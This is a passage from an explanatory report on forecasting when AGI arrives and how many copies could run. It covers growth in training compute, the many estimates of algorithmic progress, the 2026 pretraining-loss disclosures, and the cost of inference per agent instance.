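The framework links the date to the number of copies because it counts an AI as able to automate a task only if developers have enough chips to replace everyone who does it. The full *Takeoff speeds report* explains how to find the first year in which AGI exists and developers can run a chosen number of copies.

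### How fast training runs are growing

GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 took about 4 × 10²¹, 3 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, so each used about 70 times as much compute as the one before. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a long-run trend of 4.6-fold growth in training compute a year. The first model in Epoch AI's database above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI considered it plausible that the largest training cluster in 2030 would cost as little as $30 billion, if AI progress disappoints, or as much as $1 trillion, if investors expect widespread automation.

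80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, reports that growth has since slowed in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers found that the compute was better used for reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Reinforcement learning now takes most training compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so extending the 4.6-fold trend from Grok-3 would overstate the size of some leading models.

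### A worked example

Suppose a leading training run uses 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2026. Training compute grows 3.3-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year, so effective compute grows about tenfold a year.

> Years until AGI = log(requirement ÷ present effective compute) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

If AGI requires 10²⁹ FLOP with the methods of 2026, effective compute must rise a thousandfold, which takes three years. Assuming algorithms also improved threefold a year from 2020 to 2026, this requirement equals about 7 × 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 methods, close to Cotra's short-horizon anchor.

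The table varies the compute requirement by two orders of magnitude in each direction. It takes the chip stock from the previous section's slower projection, in which capex grows 41 percent a year from 2027 and chips become 30 percent more cost-effective each year.

| Requirement with 2026 methods | Date reached | Physical FLOP in the run | World stock of AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | End of 2027 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 104 million H100e |
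| 10²⁹ | End of 2029 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 384 million H100e |
| 10³¹ | End of 2031 | 4 × 10²⁸ | 1.3 billion H100e |

Each hundredfold change in the requirement moves the date by two years and changes the chip stock by a factor of about 3.5. The later figures are less reliable, because shortages of power or chips could slow growth around 2030. If sales instead kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock would reach 5.4 billion H100e at the end of 2031. At the efficiency of a GB200, those chips would draw more than 4,000 gigawatts, so it is unreasonable to extend that trend so far.

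The number of instances would probably change less than the chip stock. Physical training compute grows about elevenfold from one row to the next. Under the scaling law above, the best model size then grows about threefold, and so does the compute the model needs per token. This increase in compute per token would cancel most of the gain in chips unless better algorithms also let the model run on less compute.

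Developers could also reach AGI ahead of the trend by putting more of their chips into one run. An H100e working at 40 percent of its 16-bit speed does about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days, so the run in the middle row would use only about a million of them. A leading developer might have 12 to 28 million at the end of 2027. If it used 10 million for a single 100-day run, it would reach 10²⁹ effective FLOP about two years early, when the world had 104 million H100e instead of 384 million. This would be a large gamble on one model, because the developer would have to take those chips from customers and experiments and coordinate them across many sites.

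### Extrapolating capabilities under a compute slowdown

A newer approach extrapolates what AI can do instead of guessing how much compute AGI would need. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long human experts take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons for software tasks doubled about every seven months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect this trend.

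In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, with A standing for the quality of algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which take compute E:

> Rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A higher β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly, and λ measures how much additional experiments help. If experimental compute grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ ÷ β times that of E. Provided that training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, the result is:

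> Growth rate of time horizon = s × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of research compute

Here s is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 percent. Whitfill and colleagues inferred that s is constant because compute and time horizons had both grown at steady rates. If s is constant, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

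They checked this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families, each trained with the same methods at several sizes. One shared slope explained about 91 percent of the variation in time horizon within the families, or 95 percent after correcting for how each model's compute was split between size and data. This support is limited because they estimated many of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the gains levelled off somewhat in the largest models.

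Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. Diminishing returns would lengthen the delays further, from two years to seven for week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability.

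The model assumes that compute alone limits algorithmic progress. Including human researchers in the model changes its results little, since halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45 percent. Including AI researchers could change the results much more, but the model assumes there is no software feedback loop, so its dates hold only until such a loop begins.

Progress since 2024 has also been faster than the seven-month trend. 80,000 Hours reports that time horizons have doubled every four months, and that leading models in September 2026 could do tasks of more than 16 hours at 50 percent reliability and about three hours at 80 percent. Faster compute growth explains only part of this. In OpenAI's data, compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so if a company quadruples its compute each year, its models' time horizon should double every six months. Reinforcement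 learning may explain the rest. Its share of training compute rose from a tiny fraction in 2024 to the majority, so from now on the compute used for it can grow only about as fast as the total.

If the four-month pace continues, AI will do month-long tasks at 80 percent reliability in the second half of 2028. At the old pace, it would reach that point in early 2030. The slower projection gives more than twice as many chips by then. METR's tasks mostly involve software and have clearer goals than many jobs, so AGI could come later than this milestone.

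Slower growth in compute can delay AGI and leave it with more chips to run on when it arrives. Suppose that the growth rates in the worked example halve from the end of 2029, so that training compute grows 1.8-fold a year and algorithms improve 1.7-fold. Training runs would then meet the highest requirement, 10³¹ FLOP, at the end of 2033 instead of 2031. Even if the growth rate of chip sales halved too, the stock would reach about 2 billion H100e by the end of 2033, compared with 1.3 billion in 2031 without the slowdown.

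### Objections to a compute threshold

A shortage of data could hold AGI back before a shortage of training compute does, and Davidson acknowledges that the framework leaves out data and training environments. A commenter on Cotra's post replied that her method can allow for this if the forecaster raises the compute requirement and replaces the trend in algorithms with one for data collection. But the date then depends mainly on a guess about data.

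Reinforcement learning has eased the shortage in mathematics and coding, where a model can generate solutions, check them and train on the correct ones. This is harder for business strategy and other work without quick, clear answers. The objection therefore matters most for definitions of AGI that cover nearly all professional work.

Critics also doubt that the brain reveals much about the compute an AI needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, distrusted the biological anchors and expected a new approach to AI to make them irrelevant. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that much of this criticism attacked assumptions Cotra had not made. He defended the method as a way to set limits on the date in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

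The anchors help to set limits. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods, so developers have passed the median of the lifetime anchor without producing AGI. The anchors are much less useful for choosing one year, because modest changes to the inputs can move the date by decades, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out. Faster growth makes the date less sensitive to such changes. A hundredfold error in the compute requirement shifts the date by 3.6 years at the growth rate Cotra expected, but by only two years if effective compute grows tenfold a year.

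Newer training methods also make it harder to define a single run. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Forecasters can add up the compute from every stage, including the compute used to generate the model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

Reasoning at run time is a bigger problem for the idea of a fixed requirement, because a model can do better by thinking for longer. 80,000 Hours estimates that a user could pay 100,000 times the usual price to get capabilities that would otherwise be two years away. Davidson's framework allows for this by letting developers use more compute at run time to reach full automation sooner. But an AGI reached early this way would be extremely expensive to run. If each instance needed 100,000 times the usual compute, chips that could support 10 million ordinary instances would support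 only 100.

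## Measuring algorithmic progress in training

The last worked example assumed that algorithms improve threefold a year. Published estimates of this rate vary widely. Epoch AI's literature survey, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, reports error ranges that stretch from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

The rate is a ratio:

> Yearly rate = compute that last year's methods need for a result ÷ compute that this year's methods need for the same result

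The result can be a level of loss or a score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks. If a model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train last year and developers can now match it with 2.5 × 10²⁴, the rate is fourfold a year. Some sources instead give a halving time, which in months is 12 × log 2 ÷ log(rate). Required compute halves every 7.6 months at a threefold rate, every 4.6 at a sixfold rate and every 3.6 at a tenfold rate. "Methods" here means everything except the amount of compute, including the training data, which is why Epoch AI prefers the name "software progress".

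Nobody can directly observe the rate of algorithmic progress in training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens it to productivity, which economists estimate as the growth in output that additional labour and capital do not explain. Similarly, researchers credit algorithms with whatever improvement in capability additional compute does not explain. Any error in their figures for compute or capability therefore carries over into the estimated rate.

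### Adding time to a scaling law

One method takes the formula for loss from the previous section and lets parameters and data count for more each year:

> Loss = floor + a ÷ (N × pᵗ)^α + b ÷ (D × qᵗ)^β

Here t is the number of years since a base date. If p is 1.5, a model with a billion parameters performs as well as a model from the year before with 1.5 billion. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of p × q each year. If p is 1.5 and q is 2, it falls by a factor of three.

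In 2024, a team led by Anson Ho fitted a formula of this kind to hundreds of language models. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. It put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000-fold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) later tried to explain that figure.

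Other estimates are close to this one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares it with Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold and a threefold estimate based on falling prices. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Amodei's figure is a guess and the threefold estimate is an inference about efficiency from what companies charge.

The fit is also fragile. Later models generally used more compute, so it is hard to separate the effect of compute on the loss from that of better algorithms. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the rate in either direction, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the 95 percent interval for the rate runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

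### Putting models on one capability scale

Loss is only a stand-in for what users care about, which is whether a model can do a task. Benchmarks measure that more directly, but models soon get nearly everything right on an old benchmark, and early models get nothing right on a new one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by joining 38 benchmarks into one scale. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumed:

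> Score = S-curve of (slope × (capability − difficulty))

A model scores 50 percent on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, a computer can find the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce all 1,324 scores in the data. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65.

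To get from capability to algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues related it to training compute F:

> Capability = k × ln F + b

The term b stands for the quality of the methods, and k for how much additional compute helps. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained models of four sizes in each generation with the same methods, so differences within a generation come from compute. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Better methods therefore raised capability each year as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, would have.

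The estimate is most vulnerable to error in k, because k divides the exponent. The rate is 4-fold with k from the Llama 2 models and 20-fold with k from Llama 3.1. Across all three generations, the intervals run from 1-fold to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but had no firm reason to drop it. They also tried estimating k from all models at once, which gave rates of 2.7-fold to 3.5-fold. These rates are probably too low, because newer models have both more compute and better methods, and the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to compute.

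A simpler approach, which avoids k, is to pick a level of capability, find models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. With few models, the resulting rate can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that to a year gives a rate of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold. Comparisons over longer periods are more useful. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on a test of general knowledge. From this comparison, Epoch AI estimates progress of two- to fivefold a year.

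### Removing one innovation at a time

The methods described so far estimate progress using the finished models of many companies. In an ablation experiment, a researcher removes one innovation from a training recipe and measures how much more compute the recipe then needs to reach the same loss.

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, by reversing changes developers had made to transformers since 2017. These included new ways of tracking word order, keeping the numbers inside the network in range and adjusting the weights during training. Most of the changes saved less than half the compute on their own, and their gains overlapped. Together with the move to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, the changes reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying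 the separate gains would give 21.7-fold. A forecaster who multiplies the improvements announced in individual papers will therefore overestimate the total.

Three more innovations were hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates of the gains from other research: about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, 3-fold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. That raises the total to 76-fold, still 290 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

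They found most of the missing gain by repeating the comparison at several sizes. A transformer's loss above the floor scaled as compute to the power −0.093, and an LSTM's as compute to the power −0.067. So each tenfold increase in a transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4, from roughly 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 15-fold at 10¹⁶.

Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives this breakdown:

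| Change between 2012 and 2023 | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Growing data as fast as parameters | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The second row refers to a correction from 2022, when researchers found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of training data. This mistake wastes more compute as models grow, so the gain from fixing it also depends on scale. The total is 2.1-fold a year, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

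The total is very uncertain because the largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers four to five orders of magnitude of compute. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total would be anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, a range that includes the original 22,000. Researchers have also put much less effort into scaling LSTMs well, and better settings might narrow the gap. But the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the total in all of these variations, which matters more to a forecaster than the total itself.

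### When a gain grows with compute

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. If the gain rises smoothly between those points, it follows this formula:

> Gain = 1.1 × (training compute ÷ 10²⁰)^0.112

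| Training compute | Gain | Compute the old design would need |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.1 | 1.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 10²² FLOP | 1.8 | 1.8 × 10²² |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.1 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.0 | 4.0 × 10²⁵ |

A forecaster who treats the gain as fixed can estimate a run's effective compute as too low or too high. If they test the design at 10²⁰ FLOP and apply the 1.1 to a run of 10²⁵, their estimate will be too low by a factor of 3.6. It will be too high by the same factor if they apply the gain measured at 10²⁵ to a university's run of 10²⁰.

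A subtler problem arises when forecasters extrapolate efficiency gains over time without accounting for compute growth. Suppose developers adopted the design when their largest run was 10²⁰ FLOP, then increased compute tenfold a year for five years. Their efficiency relative to the old design would have risen about 30 percent a year without any new invention. A forecaster who extends that trend for another five years will expect a 14.5-fold gain over the old design. The gain would reach only 7.6-fold if compute grew tenfold every two years instead, and would stay at fourfold if compute stopped growing.

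Real estimates have the same weakness. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows about 63 percent a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about twofold. A high rate of progress against an old baseline is therefore compatible with no progress beyond today's methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms improve capability only if there is enough training compute to exploit them.

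Davidson suggests a correction that requires a company's internal data. Suppose a company trained a model on 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one on 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, and that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model. The usual calculation gives a 3.3-fold gain. Under Davidson's correction, the company would instead use its 2026 methods to train a model on 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain that doesn't depend on more compute is 2.5-fold. Forecasters need this lower figure when they consider scenarios in which AI improves algorithms while the stock of chips barely grows.

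The correction is small in this example because the comparison goes back only one year. Davidson thinks AI companies also measure their progress against recent methods, so their internal figures would be only slightly too high. Estimates that go back to LSTMs would be much too high for the same purpose.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026

Outsiders have to guess how much compute a company used and how good its models were before release. In late 2026, two companies published some of their own figures.

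OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) released the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November, measured in log-perplexity, or average loss per token. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

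Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

That does not mean algorithms began to improve seven times as fast, because a loss curve shows the combined effect of compute, data and algorithms. Separating them requires knowing the compute behind each model. A commenter, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that a model from around March 2026 combined the research accumulated over that time, so gains that normally arrive gradually came all at once. This explanation fits the timing of the break. If it is right, the steep part of the curve is a poor basis for estimating a long-term rate,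 and the average over the whole period would be safer.

OpenAI measured loss on code from its own codebase, which further limits what we can infer from the curve. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the results as evidence that pretraining still works, and they support that conclusion well. But a company could also lower this loss by training on more code, without improving its models as much at other work.

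On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. The Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP included some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, cited in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), said the true figure was in many cases far below 10²⁶. Because each company uses its own code as test data, outsiders can compare the slopes of the two loss curves but not their levels.

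If outsiders overestimate every model's training compute by the same factor, the errors cancel and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress stays the same. If they overestimate compute only for recent models, they credit compute with gains that came from algorithms, and their estimated rate is too low. For instance, an analyst who compares models released two years apart might find a sixfold yearly rate. If the newer model took a third of the compute the analyst assumed, the true rate is 6 × √3, or about tenfold per year.

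Kaplan's disclosure also matters for the argument about scale, because gains that depend on larger training runs cannot explain progress in a period when training runs hardly grew. Epoch AI had already made this point about capabilities in the year before its survey, and thought better data was the more likely cause. Scale dependence therefore seems to explain progress up to 2023 better than progress since then.

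### What loss misses

Pretraining loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect anything a model learns in that later stage. Figures from Kaplan's post, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show how much a model can learn there. The index in the last column combines results from many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
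| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than either but scores only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

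Rates based on loss are therefore too low for forecasting what models can do. *What's going on with AI progress and trends*, from May 2025, estimates progress at somewhat under threefold a year in loss alone and about 4.5-fold overall on useful tasks. Epoch AI's survey cites an estimate that the first reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to think at length before answering, did as well on science and mathematics tests as ordinary models trained with ten times as much compute. Reasoning models also cost more to run because they write many more tokens for each answer.

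It is less clear whether reinforcement learning raised the yearly rate permanently or gave a one-time boost. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by 0.35 units a year until about April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that this speed-up came mostly from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models had a similar twofold speed-up only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that each speed-up followed from the company's move to large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, a forecaster who expects a third acceleration because there have already been two is counting the same innovation twice.

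Omitting compute for reinforcement learning, which is now the larger part of training compute, causes another error. An analyst who counts only pretraining FLOP will mistake the effect of this additional compute for better algorithms. Published estimates include little of it because companies have released little data on compute after pretraining.

### Data, distillation and training for the test

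Better training data can look like better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the two by pairing each year's public training recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public dataset. They trained models on these combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data cut the compute requirement 12-fold and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. If these gains multiply, the total is 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. Better recipes alone contributed 1.24-fold a year.

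Gundlach and colleagues had allowed for only a threefold gain from data. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because loss on a fixed set of text is a poor measure of data quality. Training on cleaner textbooks may improve a model's answers to exam questions without improving its predictions of ordinary web pages. Both results come from small runs, so they don't establish how much data contributes in the largest ones. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and training environments, so a forecaster who expects the trend to continue is assuming that this spending will continue too.

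Distillation inflates the estimates more directly. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and analysts usually count only the small model's compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. This helps anyone who wants a cheap model, but it does little to advance the frontier, because somebody has to train the teacher first. Ho and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled, and including them changed the rate only from about sixfold to fivefold. However, companies often do not say which of their models are distilled, and even leading models such as o3 may be partly distilled from a larger one.

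Developers also choose training data and practice problems that resemble the benchmarks, so scores rise faster than ability at ordinary work. This is most likely to distort the highest estimates of progress, because they measure how much less compute later models need to match an earlier model's scores. In the discussion of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, slopes at several levels of capability imply that the compute needed falls 16- to 26-fold each year. One participant found that reasonable for benchmark scores but thought it overstated real progress. These rates also describe how fast followers catch up, while a forecast of the first AGI needs the rate at which leaders advance.

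Loss avoids some of these problems, but companies could also manipulate it if they had a reason to lower it. Pachocki proposed using perplexity to set shared limits on development. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) objects that companies could build very capable models whose measured perplexity stays high. A loss curve published under such limits would be weaker evidence than the 2026 curves.

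### Choosing a rate

The main estimates differ partly because they measure different things.

| What the estimate covers | Central rate per year | Published range |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks, public recipes and data, runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.9-fold | none |
| Loss, 2012 to 2023, built up from single innovations | 2.1-fold | 1.8 to 2.6 |
| Loss, scaling law with a time term | 2.8-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Useful tasks, informal estimate from 2025 | 4.5-fold | none |
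| Benchmarks joined into one scale | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| All training, including reinforcement learning | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The range in the second row covers only the 25 percent change in the exponent gap, spread over eleven years. The last row gives the best guess from Epoch AI's survey, with an 80 percent interval. The survey's author warns that this guess might change from day to day.

A central rate of fivefold a year is reasonable for forecasting AGI at a leading company, with an 80 percent range of twofold to twelvefold. The central rate should be higher than the loss-based rates because AGI depends on abilities that reinforcement learning improves, but lower than tenfold because part of the recent gain probably came from a single shift in training methods, and because benchmark scores overstate progress on real work.

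In the previous section's example, a threefold rate let developers reach the middle requirement at the end of 2029. At fivefold, they would reach it in mid-2029. Across the range of twofold to twelvefold, the date moves from the summer of 2030 to late 2028.

The rate should also match how the requirement is stated. The loss-based rate of about threefold suits a requirement stated as a level of loss, as in the Direct Approach. If the requirement is stated in benchmark scores or time horizons, a forecaster should use the higher rate. That rate already includes much of the gain from reinforcement learning, so the forecaster should not add that gain again. The compute multiplied by the rate should also include the compute used for reinforcement learning.

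If compute growth slows, the forecaster should lower the rate as well:

> Adjusted rate = R^(1 − s + s × c)

R is the normal rate, s is the share of progress that depends on growing compute, measured on a log scale, and c is the new growth rate of compute as a fraction of the old one, also on a log scale. Gundlach and colleagues' breakdown gives an s of 88 percent, while Davidson's invented example gives 24 percent. With a middle value of 50 percent, a fivefold rate falls to 3.3-fold if compute growth halves and to 2.2-fold if compute stops growing. With s at 88 percent, it falls to 1.2-fold if compute stops growing. The choice of s therefore matters little while companies keep scaling up, but it matters a great deal in forecasts where chips, power or money run short.

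## Estimating what one running instance costs

The number of AGI copies the projected chips can run depends on how much compute each copy uses. The simplest estimate divides the chips' peak FLOP/s by 2N, the number of operations a model with N active parameters performs per token. For one large 2026 model, this gives about 28 times as many tokens per second as the chips would actually produce, and the error is larger for agents that work with long texts.

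### From one user to a full rack

*Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) describes hardware by four properties that limit how fast a model runs: arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can fetch data from memory), memory capacity, and the delay when chips synchronise their work. The 2N rule accounts only for arithmetic speed.

Sevilla works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model has a trillion weights, 32 billion of them active for each token, and each weight takes up half a byte. It runs on a rack of 72 linked GB200 chips, which together can do 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second on 4-bit numbers and fetch 576 terabytes a second from memory.

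If the rack served only one user, it would have to fetch 16 gigabytes of active weights for each token, which takes 28 microseconds. The arithmetic for each token takes less than a tenth of a microsecond, so the processors would be idle more than 99 percent of the time.

Developers avoid this waste by batching, which means handling many users' requests together. The rack fetches each weight once and uses it for everyone in the batch. Different tokens need different parts of the model, so a large batch requires all trillion weights. Fetching them takes 0.87 milliseconds, which is very little per user when hundreds share the batch. In Sevilla's example, adding users raises the rack's output until there are about 870. After that, the processors are fully busy, and additional users only slow everyone down.

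Serving more users at once in larger batches makes tokens cheaper but slower. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) calls this the fundamental trade-off in inference. In Sevilla's idealised formula, a rack with 870 users gives each one about 770 tokens a second. With only 100 users, each would get about 1,090, but the rack's total output would fall by more than 80 percent. Tokens that arrive 40 percent faster would cost about six times as much. A forecaster who assumes that AGI copies will think at many times human speed should expect fewer tokens in total from the same chips.

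A 2026 benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis measures how many coding agents a system can run per megawatt while each meets set targets for output speed and response time. It does this by replaying the work of real coding agents.

Some techniques get around part of the trade-off. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Sevilla estimates that this triples the speed of generating text when memory bandwidth is the limit, and raises a rack's total output by 1.6 to 2 times.

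### The memory an agent needs

A model uses every earlier token in the conversation each time it generates a new one. To avoid recomputing the intermediate results for those earlier tokens, the chips store them in the KV cache. For Kimi K2.6, the cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token, or 4.5 gigabytes for a conversation of 128,000 tokens and 35 gigabytes for a million.

A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory. Once the weights of Kimi K2.6 are loaded, it has room for about 2,900 conversations of 128,000 tokens, or 370 of a million. The rack counts as 182 H100e, so each H100e can hold about 16 of the shorter conversations or two of the longer ones. The toy developer in the first section ran 20 instances per H100e. With long conversations, its chips would run out of memory before computing power, even with a model this small.

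Developers can move an agent's cache to cheaper memory while the agent waits for a program to finish. This lets them keep more agents open at once, but it doesn't increase the number that can generate text at the same time.

Long conversations also need more arithmetic. The AI company Applied Compute notes that doubling a request's input more than doubles the cost of serving it. A forecaster who uses the cost of an average-length request will therefore underestimate the average cost per request, because long requests raise the average more than short ones lower it.

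### Why the simple estimate is too high

Sevilla's short requests have 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, which is typical of general use. The output of one rack shrinks as each neglected cost enters the calculation:

| What the calculation includes | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s ÷ 2N | 11 million |
| Reading eight input tokens for each output token | 1.25 million |
| Looking back over the conversation | about 640,000 |
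| Hardware running below its rated speed | 400,000 |

Many forecasts count only the tokens an AI writes, so the largest correction is to include its input. For the last step, Sevilla compared the theory with 111 test runs and found that the chips reached about 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated memory bandwidth.

Longer inputs make the difference much bigger. Sevilla estimated how many tokens a second all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce with Kimi K2.6. Dividing their combined peak speed by 2N gives about 660 billion tokens a second.

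| Input and output tokens per request | Output per second | Output as share of simple estimate | Input and output as share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 3% | 27% |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 0.9% | 24% |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 billion | 0.08% | 10% |

The bottom row is too pessimistic for most agents, because Sevilla treats every request as new. An agent works in many turns and keeps most of its context from one to the next. In *AgentX*, a benchmark built from real coding sessions (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), chips could reuse stored results for more than 95 percent of the input. At that rate, a request with 128,000 input tokens would have only about 6,400 new ones to process. Reuse saves arithmetic but makes the shortage of memory worse, since the chips have to keep the stored results.

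The utilisation rate in the instance equation has to cover all of this. Sevilla's short requests give a rate of about 7 percent when measured against 8-bit peak speed, the same basis used for H100e. That is near the bottom of the 5 to 30 percent that Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that agents' needs for arithmetic, bandwidth and memory vary greatly between uses, so no single rate fits all of them. For agents with long contexts, 2 to 10 percent is a sensible range. Measured tokens per second already reflect utilisation, so a forecaster who starts from them should not apply the rate again.

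Chips also sit idle when customers are asleep. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary* defines "billable utilization" as the share of serving capacity that paying customers use. A developer with an AGI could run its own research agents during those idle hours, so less capacity should go unused than with a chatbot.

### Capacity for agents has grown faster than FLOP/s

Suppose a new chip has twice the H100's arithmetic speed and four times its memory bandwidth. It counts as two H100e, but it could run up to four times as many agents as an H100 when bandwidth is the limit. Epoch AI introduced its Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to capture such differences. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) rates chips on memory and communication with other chips as well as on FLOP/s.

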